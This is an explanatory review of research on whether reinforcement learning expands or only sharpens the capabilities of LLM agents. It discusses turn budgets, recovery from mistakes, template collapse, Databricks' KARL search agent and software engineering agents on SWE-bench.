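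The gap between the two models could shrink at small turn budgets simply because some tasks are impossible in so few turns, so both models fail them regardless of training. If the shortest safe path across a FrozenLake map takes 20 moves, no agent can finish in 17. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated the share of tasks that a perfect agent could solve at each budget. They used the shortest path on each map for FrozenLake and the number of calls in the official solutions for BFCL. On DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, a single correct submission is enough, so the limit is 100% at any budget.

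The limits do fall on FrozenLake and BFCL, but both models remain well below them. The DeepCoder-MT result is conclusive because every problem there can be solved in one turn, and the trained model still did worse than its base.

The training reward is a more likely cause. A program that passes on the tenth submission gets the same reward as one that passes on the first, so the agent loses nothing by submitting a rough first draft if the test results help it write a better one. An agent that learns to work this way will do badly when it has only two or three submissions. It also gets no practice at adapting to the submission limit in its prompt, because standard training never changes that limit for a given task.

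Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to use whatever budget it has, in tokens as well as turns. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* describes a single-turn code model, which Yue and colleagues also tested, and reports its accuracy on recent programming problems at several limits on response length. With 16,000 tokens, the trained model scored 45.6% and its base model 50.2%. The trained model led by 57.9% to 53.0% with 32,000 tokens and by 60.6% to 53.0% with 64,000. Agentica explains that the trained model writes longer responses, which the shortest limit often cuts off.

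### BudgetMix

If the agents did badly with few turns because they had never practised under such limits, training them that way should help. BudgetMix, the training method that Zhu and colleagues propose, makes one change to the standard procedure. For each group of attempts, it picks a random budget between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. It includes the budget in the prompt and gives no reward to an attempt that runs out of turns.

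Averaged over tasks, models and algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by 7.5 points at a quarter of the full turn budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about 1 at the full budget. At a quarter of the budget, it also beat the base model in all 24 combinations of task, model size and algorithm. The reversal on DeepCoder-MT therefore comes from training at a single budget and is not inevitable with reinforcement learning.

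Even after practising with short budgets, agents gained more from training when they had more turns. The two tasks that an agent can solve in one turn give the cleanest comparison. On DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix with GRPO put Qwen3-8B 2.7 points above the base model at a quarter of the turns and 10.0 points above it at the full budget. On InterCode-SQL, the leads were 3.3 and 9.6 points. The gain on these tasks was roughly three times as large when the agent had time to see results and respond. This is the paper's best evidence that interaction adds something to what reinforcement learning can teach, although at eight attempts the gain could still be sharpening.

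More detailed rewards helped in some cases. On FrozenLake, GiGPO and PPO kept the trained models level with or ahead of the base models at a quarter of the turns. GiGPO can work there because attempts often pass through the same square, which lets it compare them from that point. On DeepCoder-MT, two attempts at a problem rarely contain the same program, so GiGPO has few situations to compare, and the early deficit remained. Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score each action from 0 to 10 during training, but this did not help consistently either.

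### The next action, before and after a mistake

Because the results depended on turns, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the trained agent makes better decisions at each step. They collected situations from the middle of attempts, half from the base model and half from the trained one. They had each model choose its next action 16 times in each situation, then compared the average quality of the two models' actions. These tests used Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, on the two tasks where a program can score a single action.

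On DeepCoder-MT, the score of an action is the share of unit tests that the new program passes. On FrozenLake, it is Q*, the discounted reward the agent would get if it made that move and then played perfectly. A step in the wrong direction normally adds two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, so it lowers the score by about 10%. A step into a hole lowers the score to zero.

The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. Some of the rest may be ties, especially on FrozenLake, where both models could choose the best move all 16 times. But the trained model's average action quality over all situations was also no higher, and perhaps slightly lower. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.10.

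However, submitting a program that fails can still be useful if its errors reveal what is wrong, and the unit-test score doesn't measure this. The decline may be partly due to the agent learning to use submissions as experiments.

After a mistake, the result was the reverse. Zhu and colleagues created mistakes on FrozenLake by inserting a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT by having a smaller model damage the agent's current program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then had the better next action in 65.7% of situations on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from the same mistakes, the trained model eventually succeeded in 51.3% of cases on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and in 38.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%.

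The success rates alone do not show that the trained model is especially good at recovering from mistakes. It also succeeds more often from the start of a task, so it should do better from most later points. The paper does not give the matching success rates from situations without an inserted mistake. The change in the quality of the next action is stronger evidence, because the trained model goes from slightly worse to clearly better.

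On FrozenLake even that change is a little odd, because a wrong step leaves the agent on an ordinary square, where the best move does not depend on how it got there. But the history in the prompt now contains a move in the wrong direction. Perhaps the base model tends to keep going in the same direction, while the trained model has learned to turn back.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted mistakes only stand in for the ones agents make themselves. Their check on BFCL uses real mistakes, from 191 partial attempts in which one of the models had made a faulty tool call. Each model had one action to fix the mistake. The trained model fixed about 79 of the 191 (41.4%) and the base model about 52 (27.2%), a gap that chance would rarely produce. In the example they print, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not accept, while the base model repeated the error.

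In Liu and Qian's experiment with household tasks, a reinforcement-trained agent was also better at finishing from identical situations, so more than one paper supports the general result. The skill itself looks modest. Before training, the model could read an error message and remove an unsupported argument more than a quarter of the time, so it clearly had the ability. Training made that ability more dependable, which is sharpening at the level of a single step. Whether many such improvements can add up to solving a task previously out of reach depends on how success rates compound over a long attempt.

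Zhu and colleagues also report that the trained model makes worse decisions than the base model early in an attempt and better ones later. This may be the same finding in another form. Attempts that go well end early, so late situations are mostly ones where something has gone wrong.

### How likely the base model finds the trained model's trajectories

Zhu and colleagues explain how an agent could get past its base model's boundary without choosing better actions. Each action might be easy for the base model to take, even though it would almost never produce the whole sequence. To test this, they measured the probability that the agent and its base model each assign to the other's behaviour on Terminal-Bench.

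The average negative log-likelihood of a single action under the base model was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. A higher number means a less probable action, and the difference of 1.95 corresponds to a factor of about seven in probability. The two distributions overlap a great deal, so most of the trained model's actions would not be unusual for the base model.

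For whole trajectories they used the log-likelihood ratio, which adds up the following over all turns:

log π_RL(response | history) − log π_B(response | history)

Here π_RL is the trained model, π_B is the base model, and a response includes the reasoning as well as the action. The environment's replies cancel because they have the same probability under both models. Successful trajectories from the trained model had a total of about 228, which, taken literally, means the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely as the base model to write them. For successful trajectories from the base model, the total was about 26.

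The trouble is that almost any training would produce a large positive number for the trained model's own trajectories. If they are fair samples from that model, the average ratio over all of them is the KL divergence between the two models, which cannot be negative:

average of log π_RL(τ) − log π_B(τ), for τ from π_RL = KL(π_RL ‖ π_B) ≥ 0

Because the ratio counts the words of the reasoning, changes in style contribute to it as much as changes in strategy. A model that had learned only to begin each thought with a different phrase would also assign higher probability to its own trajectories than the base model does, and the gap would grow with every turn.

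Zhu and colleagues did control for length. They paired trajectories from the two models on the same task whose token counts differed by at most 10%, and the difference was still 186 on Terminal-Bench and 806 on BFCL. This rules out length as the whole explanation, but it does not control for a model's preference for its own style. The BFCL result also suggests that the ratio is a poor guide to ability. The ratio is more than four times as large on BFCL as on Terminal-Bench, yet GRPO raised the smaller model's pass@8 on BFCL by only about four points.

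Any particular trajectory can be extremely improbable even on a task that the base model nearly always solves, just as with long single-turn responses. These ratios are therefore weak evidence about which tasks the base model can solve.

The figure of 26 may be the most informative in the analysis. By the same mathematics, the average ratio over all of the base model's trajectories should be zero or below, because the base model should, on average, give its own output at least as high a probability as the trained model does. But the total for its successful trajectories was clearly positive, so the trained model gave them a higher probability than the base model did. Two things could explain this without training having produced new solutions. Training may have made the base model's existing solutions more frequent. The low sampling temperature might also contribute, because it favours typical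 wording, and a model whose probabilities have become more concentrated gives typical wording a higher probability.

The analysis is therefore compatible with the paper's account of how training could let the agent solve tasks its base model never solves, but it would look much the same if training had only made the agent more reliable on tasks the base model already solves sometimes.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the task

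Agents can also get worse in ways that are slow to show up in their success rate. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning still looks varied but depends less and less on the specific task. On FrozenLake, an agent might write many different versions of "I should head for the goal and avoid the holes" without mentioning where the holes are.

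Developers often monitor training by tracking entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. To explain why this misses the problem, Wang and colleagues split the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts, where X is everything the agent has been shown so far:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The last term measures how varied the reasoning is when the agent sees the same input repeatedly, and it can stay high throughout. The term I(X; Z), called mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input, and it falls in template collapse.

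They estimated it with a matching test. For a given piece of reasoning, they calculated the probability the model assigned to it after each input in the batch, then checked whether the input that had actually produced it gave the highest probability. If an agent's reasoning didn't depend on its input, the test would pick the right input out of 64 only 1.6% of the time.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 updates on tasks that included FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The matching score fell well before the success rate did, while the variety of the reasoning for a given input stayed high. Across runs with different settings, a version of the mutual-information measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. Because +0.39 is moderate, the measure is better used to warn of falling success than to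 replace testing the agent.

The proposed cause involves groups of attempts that all get the same reward, which give GRPO no learning signal. Many training systems also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model and a bonus for varied output, and these apply to every task, whatever the rewards. On a task the agent always fails, only the penalty and bonus still affect training. Over many updates, they can make the agent's reasoning more similar across tasks.

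Wang and colleagues tested this by training on different quarters of the Sokoban tasks, ranked by how much the rewards varied between attempts. Success reached 21.1% with the most variable quarter and 11.0% with the least variable, and the matching score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. They then skipped tasks whose rewards varied little. With PPO, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO on FrozenLake, it lowered success by three points.

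None of these experiments measured pass@k at large k, so they do not show that template collapse shrinks an agent's capability boundary. They do give a reason to expect problems from simply training agents for longer, since an agent that reasons by template should struggle most with unusual tasks. Zhu and colleagues used a small penalty of the relevant kind and did not test for template collapse. Their trained agents were still ahead at 128 attempts, so any damage from template collapse did not outweigh the gains on average.

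The remedy may hinder expansion because it skips the tasks that the agent always fails. In single-turn mathematics, Chen and colleagues found that training separately on such tasks did the most to preserve pass@256. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that aggressive filtering could narrow what an agent explores.

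## KARL, a document-search agent trained at larger scale

KARL is an agent that the software company Databricks built to answer questions by searching large document collections. In March 2026, Chang, Drozdov and colleagues reported in *KARL* that reinforcement learning had expanded what the agent could do, rather than only sharpening what it could already do. The agent's task is much harder than the one in the HotpotQA experiment. It searches about 100,000 web documents or nearly 27 million medical abstracts, while Zhai and colleagues' agent had ten paragraphs per question, and one attempt can take up to 200 steps. The gains are also much larger than four questions in a hundred, but the paper's direct tests for expansion stop at 16 attempts per question.

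### The agent and its training questions

The base model is GLM 4.5 Air, a large open model already designed for reasoning, coding and agent work. Its only tool is a vector search, which returns the passages closest in meaning to a query. When the record of an attempt grows too long (150,000 characters in the longest tasks), the program prompts the model to summarize it and continue from the summary. Databricks trained the model to write these summaries as well as to search.

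The training covered two tasks. BrowseComp-Plus asks for one person, place or thing that fits a list of clues scattered over many web pages. TREC-Biogen asks for a report on a biomedical question. Three trained models matter here:

- KARL-TREC had three rounds of reinforcement learning on TREC-Biogen.
- KARL-BCP trained only on BrowseComp-Plus.
- KARL had two rounds on both tasks together.

The model wrote its own training questions. Given a few examples, it explored the documents with the search tool and proposed questions and answers based on what it found. In the first round, this produced 13,882 questions for BrowseComp-Plus, of which 8,358 remained after duplicates were removed. GLM 4.5 Air completed eight attempts at each of 6,956 of these. It solved 3,394 every time, 1,293 some of the time and 2,259 never. Chang and colleagues kept only the questions it solved some of the time, then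 used another model to remove those that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, which left 1,218. For the next round, the newly trained model wrote and attempted a fresh set. According to Databricks' *Meet KARL*, training took a few thousand GPU-hours and used only synthetic data.

### Training on a stored batch

KARL's algorithm is OAPL, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, developed as an alternative to GRPO. GRPO works best when the attempts come from the current version of the model. OAPL collects a large batch from a frozen copy and trains on it for many updates. For each attempt y at a prompt x, it pushes the model toward

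β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r − V

V = β ln (average of e^(r/β) over the group)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, r is the reward and β controls how far the model may move.

If two of eight attempts succeed and β is 1, V is about 0.36, so the target is +0.64 for each success and −0.36 for each failure. A model that met these targets exactly would make each success 1.9 times as likely and each failure 0.7 times as likely, raising its success rate from 25% to about 48%. If all eight attempts fail, V and every target are 0, so a model that met the targets would leave the probabilities of those attempts unchanged.

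In this ideal form, OAPL makes every successful trajectory more likely by the same factor, like the idealised training that Wu and colleagues analysed. Any gain on the never-solved questions therefore has to come from training on other questions.

KARL's training algorithm, OAPL, also complicates the comparison with single-turn work. Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on single-turn mathematics and code, and report that it improved pass@k for k from 1 to 256 without making the model's output much less varied. KARL's gains at larger k might therefore come as much from OAPL as from multi-turn interaction. Training a version of KARL with GRPO would help to separate the two effects, but Chang and colleagues did not do this.

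### Best-of-k scores on reports

A TREC-Biogen report can be partly right, so it can receive partial credit. Each question has a list of about seven facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should include. A language model checks the report against this list, and the score reflects how many nuggets the report covers. Instead of pass@k, Chang and colleagues use max@k, the best score among k attempts, averaged over the 65 test questions.

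Three rounds of training raised the average score on one attempt from 66.0 to 85.0, which matches the base model's score when the best of eight attempts counts. The trained model's best of two attempts scores higher than the base model's best of 16. Each round raised the score at every number of attempts from one to 16. Chang and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the base model cannot solve in 16.

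The curves do not show that, because max@k does not count solved problems. An agent can raise it by putting more of the facts it already sometimes finds into one report. One of the paper's examples asks what can cause fractures in both hands without an injury, and lists nine facts for the answer to cover. The base model's two reports covered five and four of them, so its best of two is five, but together the reports covered seven. KARL covered all nine in one attempt and seven in the other. Some of its advantage came from gathering into one report facts that the base model had spread over two. The rest looks more like an increase in what the agent can find, because KARL ran separate searches on seizures and on medication, two causes that neither of the base model's reports mentioned.

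A simple model shows how much the agent's scores could rise from better gathering alone. It assumes that every question has seven facts and that the untrained agent finds each one independently with a probability of 66%, which training raises to 85%. These rates reproduce the actual scores on one attempt, and the model's other results follow from the binomial distribution.

| | Best of 1 | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
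|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 66% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Trained agent | 85% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The trained agent leads at every k in the table, although the untrained one finds every fact about two times in three. Real attempts are less independent than the model assumes, so it doesn't prove that training only sharpened KARL-TREC. But sharpening would also produce rising max@k up to k = 16.

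The score also doesn't penalize length. In the fracture example, KARL's better report was about twice as long as the base model's, and a longer report has more chances to mention a listed fact. Chang and colleagues could have tested how much this matters by asking the base model for exhaustive reports.

Another weakness is that the TREC-Biogen training questions were written using examples from the 65 test questions. The researchers removed copies and paraphrases, but the training questions probably still resemble the test questions in topic and style. BrowseComp-Plus separates the two more cleanly, drawing examples from 600 questions and testing on another 230.

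The share of listed facts that the base model never mentions in any of its 16 reports would be more relevant to the question, as would pass@k with a fixed passing score. Chang and colleagues used passing scores of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 to choose training questions in the three rounds, but they don't report pass@k using those passing scores.

### Questions with no success in sixteen attempts

BrowseComp-Plus answers are either right or wrong, so the evidence there is more direct. Chang and colleagues gave GLM 4.5 Air and KARL-BCP each 16 attempts at the synthetic questions and recorded how each question's result changed after a round of training.

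| Base model's successes | KARL-BCP: none | KARL-BCP: some | KARL-BCP: all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| Some | 1.5% | 65.2% | 33.3% |
| All 16 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 93.6% |

Of the questions that the base model never solved, the trained agent solved 37.2% on some attempts and another 1.1% on every attempt. Chang and colleagues call this direct evidence that training expanded what the model could solve, because they had removed never-solved questions before training.

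Regression to the mean could produce the same number. If the base model's true success rate on each of these questions were just under 3%, it would still fail all 16 attempts about 62% of the time. Given 16 new attempts and no training, it would succeed at least once on about 38% of the questions. A second set of 16 attempts from GLM 4.5 Air would control for this, but the paper doesn't report one.

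However, the rest of the table limits how much luck can explain. The share of questions solved on all 16 attempts rose from 50% to 53%. Together with the table, this implies that about 32% of the questions started in the top row and 18% in the middle one. If the top row consisted of questions with a true success rate just under 3%, then for every 62 that the model failed on all 16 attempts, it would have solved another 38 at least once, and those would have started in the middle row. That would put about 20% of all questions in a row that held only 18%, even before counting any question that the model solved half the time.

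The same reasoning works for other success rates. Two sets of attempts by an unchanged model are interchangeable, so about as many questions should go from no successes to some as from some to none. For luck to explain all the gains, the base model would have to fail every attempt at about 70% of the middle row's questions in a second set. That could happen only if nearly all of those questions had very low success rates. A beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) fitted to the three starting shares predicts that the base model would solve only about 5% of the never-solved questions in a second set of attempts.

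This estimate can't replace a fresh sample, because it assumes that Chang and colleagues did not use these same results to choose the questions, and because the true spread of success rates may differ from the curve. Still, training probably raised the success rate on many of these questions.

It is harder to tell whether the base model could ever have solved these questions. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, so a rise from 1% to 10% would look the same as a rise from 0% to 10%. The model also wrote up to eight questions from one exploration of the documents, so a question left out of training may draw on the same pages as one used in training.

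### The base model that would not answer

GLM 4.5 Air averaged 164 of a possible 200 steps on the questions it never solved, and it often reached the limit without giving an answer. In one test question, the agent had to name the publisher of a 1990s graphic novel from five clues. The base model named the right publisher, Sasquatch Books, in its fourth query and included the name in 29 queries overall. But it could not confirm one clue, that the author had another name matching a Star Wars character's, and it kept searching until it ran out of steps without giving an answer. A second attempt ended the same way. KARL could not confirm the clue either, but it answered correctly in both of its attempts, after 57 steps in one and seven in the other.

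The base model failed both times by the definition of pass@k, and someone using the agent would agree, even though it had found the answer. An instruction to give a best guess before the last step might have made both attempts succeed without training. Zhai and colleagues saw something similar when their untrained agent did better with a limit of two searches than with five. Chang and colleagues did not test the base model with a forced final answer, so some of the apparent expansion may come from learning to answer in time.

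Chang and colleagues sorted 460 attempts per model into types of search behaviour, using rules that agreed with human labels about 75% of the time. The base model explored and then committed to an answer in 39% of its attempts, and KARL did so in 65%. The share of long searches that never settled on an answer fell from 38% to 23%.

KARL sometimes stops too soon. On a question about a cricket match, it retrieved the right scorecard but stopped after 13 searches without adding up the runs. Chang and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate short attempts with correct ones. Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist at Databricks, defended early stopping to VentureBeat, saying that the agent usually gets the most expensive queries wrong anyway.

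### Better answers from similar documents

Chang and colleagues also found that KARL searches more widely than the base model. Over the same number of queries, it retrieved 37% more distinct documents on BrowseComp-Plus and 8% more on TREC-Biogen. This wider search would support expansion if it led the agent to evidence that the base model missed. The next table groups the same 460 attempts on BrowseComp-Plus test questions by how many of the required documents the agent had retrieved.

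| Needed documents retrieved | Base model: attempts | Base model: correct | KARL: attempts | KARL: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262 | 57.6% | 255 | 75.7% |
| Some | 119 | 45.4% | 110 | 66.4% |
| None | 79 | 0.0% | 95 | 3.2% |

KARL retrieved all the needed documents slightly less often than the base model, and retrieved none of them more often. Its wider searching therefore did not find more of the needed evidence, perhaps because it also stops earlier. If the base model had retrieved documents as KARL did but kept its own accuracy in each row, its overall score would have dropped from about 45% to 43%. KARL scored 58%, so the whole improvement came from what it did with the documents it had. When Chang and colleagues read KARL's three successes in the last row, they found that the list of needed documents is incomplete, but this is unlikely to reverse the pattern.

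That result also makes it less likely that KARL reaches answers in ways the base model cannot. GLM 4.5 Air had retrieved at least some of the needed documents in 176 of its 255 failed attempts, including 111 in which it had retrieved all of them.

### Swapping the summaries

Part of the improvement is in how the agent compresses its record. A typical BrowseComp-Plus question needs about six compressions. In two examples that Chang and colleagues print, a single compression cut about 110,000 characters to 1,100. The model loses whatever it leaves out unless it searches again. In one example, the agent was still working out which year a cricketer had entered a hall of fame when it compressed its record. Its summary kept a provisional date of 2009 but dropped the unfinished reasoning. The agent then treated 2009 as settled, overlooked a document with the right year, 2010, and answered wrongly.

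OAPL splits each trajectory at the compressions and treats every stretch of searching and every summary as a separate training example. Each example gets the whole trajectory's reward, so a summary that leaves out the key fact tends to get a reward of 0, even though nobody grades the summary itself.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the summaries had improved by having one model search while another wrote the summaries. The table shows the share of BrowseComp-Plus questions answered correctly.

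| Model that searches | Model that summarises | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | GLM 4.5 Air | 0.44 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | KARL-BCP | 0.54 |
| KARL-BCP | GLM 4.5 Air | 0.46 |
| KARL-BCP | KARL-BCP | 0.57 |

With KARL-BCP's summaries, the untrained searcher's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54, most of the way to the fully trained agent's 0.57. Training the searcher but not the summaries added only 0.02, which could easily be chance with 230 questions and one attempt at each. The 0.10 gain from the summaries is roughly twice the sampling error, and the trained searcher gained about as much when given the same summaries.

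This is the paper's best evidence that training changed a specific skill, because the untrained searcher did better with no change to its own weights. Single-turn problems do not exercise this skill. The summaries might help by keeping the right facts or by stating a conclusion that prompts the searcher to stop and answer. In the successful example that Chang and colleagues print, the agent concluded right after the compression that the summary had already solved the puzzle.

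However, the swap measures accuracy, not what either model can do given many attempts. GLM 4.5 Air may write an equally good summary one time in five. If an attempt needs six good summaries in a row, the model would then succeed about once in 16,000 attempts. Training that made good summaries routine would look like expansion at any number of attempts anyone is likely to run. A direct test would sample many summaries from the base model at the same points and measure how often one leads to a correct answer.

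### Benchmarks outside the training

Chang and colleagues tested KARL on four benchmarks it had not trained on. They also had each model make 20 attempts at a question, read its answers, and write a final one. The table shows KARL's lead over GLM 4.5 Air with and without this step.

| Benchmark | Base model, one attempt | KARL, one attempt | Lead, one attempt | Lead, 20 attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
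| BrowseComp-Plus (trained) | 44.7 | 58.5 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| TREC-Biogen (trained) | 66.0 | 80.2 | 14.2 | 5.9 |
| FreshStack, programming help | 52.9 | 55.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| FinanceBench, company reports | 72.7 | 76.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| QAMPARI, questions with many answers | 45.9 | 47.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| PMBench, internal company notes | 33.4 | 35.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

On the two trained tasks, KARL's lead over its base model shrinks by more than half when each model gets 20 attempts, as expected from sharpening. On BrowseComp-Plus, the base model scores about 65 with 20 attempts, compared with KARL's 58.5 with one attempt.

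On three of the four benchmarks KARL wasn't trained on, the lead grows instead. That fits expansion better, but combining answers differs from pass@k because the model has to recognise which of its answers are good and can run more searches before deciding. KARL may therefore lead because it combines answers better. PMBench's figures are noisy because it has only 57 questions. QAMPARI has 1,000, so its 4.8-point figure is the most reliable of the four.

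The gains on untrained tasks depended on which task the model was trained on. Across the four benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.2, KARL-BCP 51.3 and KARL-TREC 53.3, although KARL-TREC lost more than four points on FinanceBench. When each was tested on the other's training task, KARL-BCP scored two points above the base model and KARL-TREC scored two and a half points below it.

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM 4.5 Air on trajectories from KARL-TREC and KARL-BCP, and conclude that this kind of SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning. On benchmarks not used in training, the fine-tuned model averaged 59.6 with 15 attempts combined, and KARL averaged 62.7. With one attempt, however, the fine-tuned model's reported score is 59.4, well above KARL's 53.7. Either SFT generalised better on a single attempt or one of the figures is mislabelled. The fine-tuned model also learned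 from agents trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison tests ways to combine two trained skills in one model. It doesn't show whether the base model already had those skills.

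## Software engineering agents

Software engineering agents fix bugs and add features in existing codebases. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), often on a stronger model's outputs. Comparing the final agent with the model from before SFT can therefore make abilities learned from the stronger model look like gains from reinforcement learning. At least two research groups have instead compared trained agents with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, at eight or ten attempts per task, and in both cases the trained agents solved more tasks. But one of the groups also found that the model could solve almost as many tasks without reinforcement learning if it got different instructions for each attempt.

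### What a repair attempt involves

Most of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (problem reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers screened the issues in an effort led by OpenAI, according to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). For each task, the agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix.

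*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue from xarray, a data library, in which a method called swap_dims mistakenly changed the user's original dataset. The cause was in another function, which returned the original object instead of a copy. An agent that searched the code by matching text was still looking for information at step 40 and failed after 91 steps. An agent with a tool for jumping to a function's definition fixed the bug in 57 steps.

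The agent can run shell commands, view and edit files, and submit its work. The evaluator then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests check that the agent has not broken anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes.

The benchmark is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou et al., 2026) lists a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference patches from memory, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The smaller research models score much lower, so the benchmark can still measure whether training improved them. But they may also have memorized some fixes, and each extra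 attempt gives them another chance to recall one.

### SWE-Master and its starting point

Song and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which resolves 6.2% of the issues. They fine-tuned it on about 60,000 examples from two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, which raised the score to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.4%, contributing 3.6 points of the total 55.2-point gain.

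Even that small lead almost disappears with more attempts. Song and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per issue and had another model, SWE-World, predict how each patch would do on the tests. They then submitted the patch with the best predicted result. The SFT model scored 70.2% this way and the reinforcement-trained model 70.8%, so the lead fell from 18 issues to three.

This looks like sharpening, but the score also depends on how well SWE-World selects patches. Pass@8 does not depend on that selection, and it is 76.2% for the reinforcement-trained model. Song and colleagues plot the SFT model's pass@8 without stating the number, but it must be at least 70.2%, because SWE-World can select a correct patch only if there is one. The reinforcement-trained model's lead at eight attempts is therefore at most six points. If SWE-World selected equally well for both models, the SFT model's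 pass@8 would be about 75.6% and the lead would be less than one point.

### Correct patches that the agent never submitted

Early in the reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens before the agent submitted anything, so they earned no reward. Song and colleagues tested the code left by these attempts and found that 24.3% of them had already resolved the issue. About 5% of all attempts were therefore correct but counted as failures. Some agents kept rechecking a fix that worked, and others wrote tests so strict that their own correct fixes didn't pass.

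Song and colleagues changed the program to submit whatever code existed when an attempt reached its limit. A correct patch submitted this way earned half the normal reward, so the agent still had a reason to finish by itself.

If an agent fixes an issue but never submits the patch, learning to submit can look like an expansion of the set of issues it can fix. The same mistake could occur with KARL's base model, which found answers but did not give them. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by grading the code each attempt leaves behind, whether or not the agent submitted it.

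Developers disagree about how to train on attempts that reach a limit before finishing. The training of DeepSWE-Preview, an agent built from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, excluded them. When Song and colleagues did the same, rewards fell and training eventually collapsed. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, found that many of these attempts were stuck in a loop. If they are excluded, the agent is never penalised for looping, so it may loop more often.

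### Before and after, with eight or ten attempts

Golubev and colleagues trained an agent without help from a stronger model. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which resolved 11.4% of issues and often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training issues and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. They fine-tuned the model on these attempts, leaving out any step that had caused a formatting error. They then ran two stages of reinforcement learning, with ten attempts per issue.

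With ten attempts per issue, the original model resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the fine-tuned model resolved 43.0%. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, and the score reached 54.6% after the first stage and 58.4% after the second. The fairest comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the first-stage model, because the final agent was allowed twice as much text in its context during evaluation.

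Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, ran reinforcement learning on both the released Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and a version that had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on its own attempts. The fine-tuning gave more weight to attempts that found a good fix or explored widely. They trained on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 270.

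Their agent writes both a patch and a test for it. The full reward is mostly for a correct patch, but the agent earns more if its test catches deliberately broken versions of that patch. They also ran a control that rewarded only correct patches, which is closer to ordinary RLVR.

| Training run | Attempts (k) | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@k, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, first stage | 10 | 20.5% → 35.7% | 43.0% → 54.6% |
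| Mohsin and colleagues, from the released model | 8 | 31.9% → 35.9% | 46.7% → 53.7% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, from SFT, correct patches only | 8 | 35.2% → 39.6% | 51.1% → 56.7% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, from SFT, full reward | 8 | 35.2% → 43.0% | 51.1% → 60.7% |

The trained agent leads in every row, and in the last three its lead is larger with eight attempts than with one. The result from Golubev and colleagues is unlikely to be luck. Their agent resolved 58 more issues out of 500, and chance would produce a net gain that large at most about 1% of the time, however many issues only one of the two models resolved.

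The control run's net gain of 15 issues out of 270 is less certain. Mohsin and colleagues do not report gains and losses separately, but if the run gained 33 issues and lost 18, for example, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

A lead at eight or ten attempts is weak evidence about the capability boundary. A model that fails an issue eight times could still have a success rate as high as 31% on it, or 26% after ten failures. Sharpening could also produce a lead that grows with the number of attempts, because a small rise in a low success rate adds more to pass@8 than to pass@1. In single-turn mathematics and code, the base models typically caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and neither group tested that many.

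The sampling settings may also have limited the starting models' performance. Golubev and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-offs for unlikely tokens, but tested each model with its developer's default settings. Mohsin and colleagues always chose the most likely token in the first of eight attempts and used a temperature of 0.7 in the other seven.

Memorised fixes probably do not explain the whole gain. Golubev and colleagues also tested their agents on two recent collections of issues, which seem from the scores to contain 40 and 41 issues. With ten attempts at each issue, the fine-tuned model resolved 36 of the 81 and the first-stage agent resolved 44. That gain of about ten percentage points is close to the 11.6 on SWE-bench Verified, although a difference of eight issues could easily be luck.

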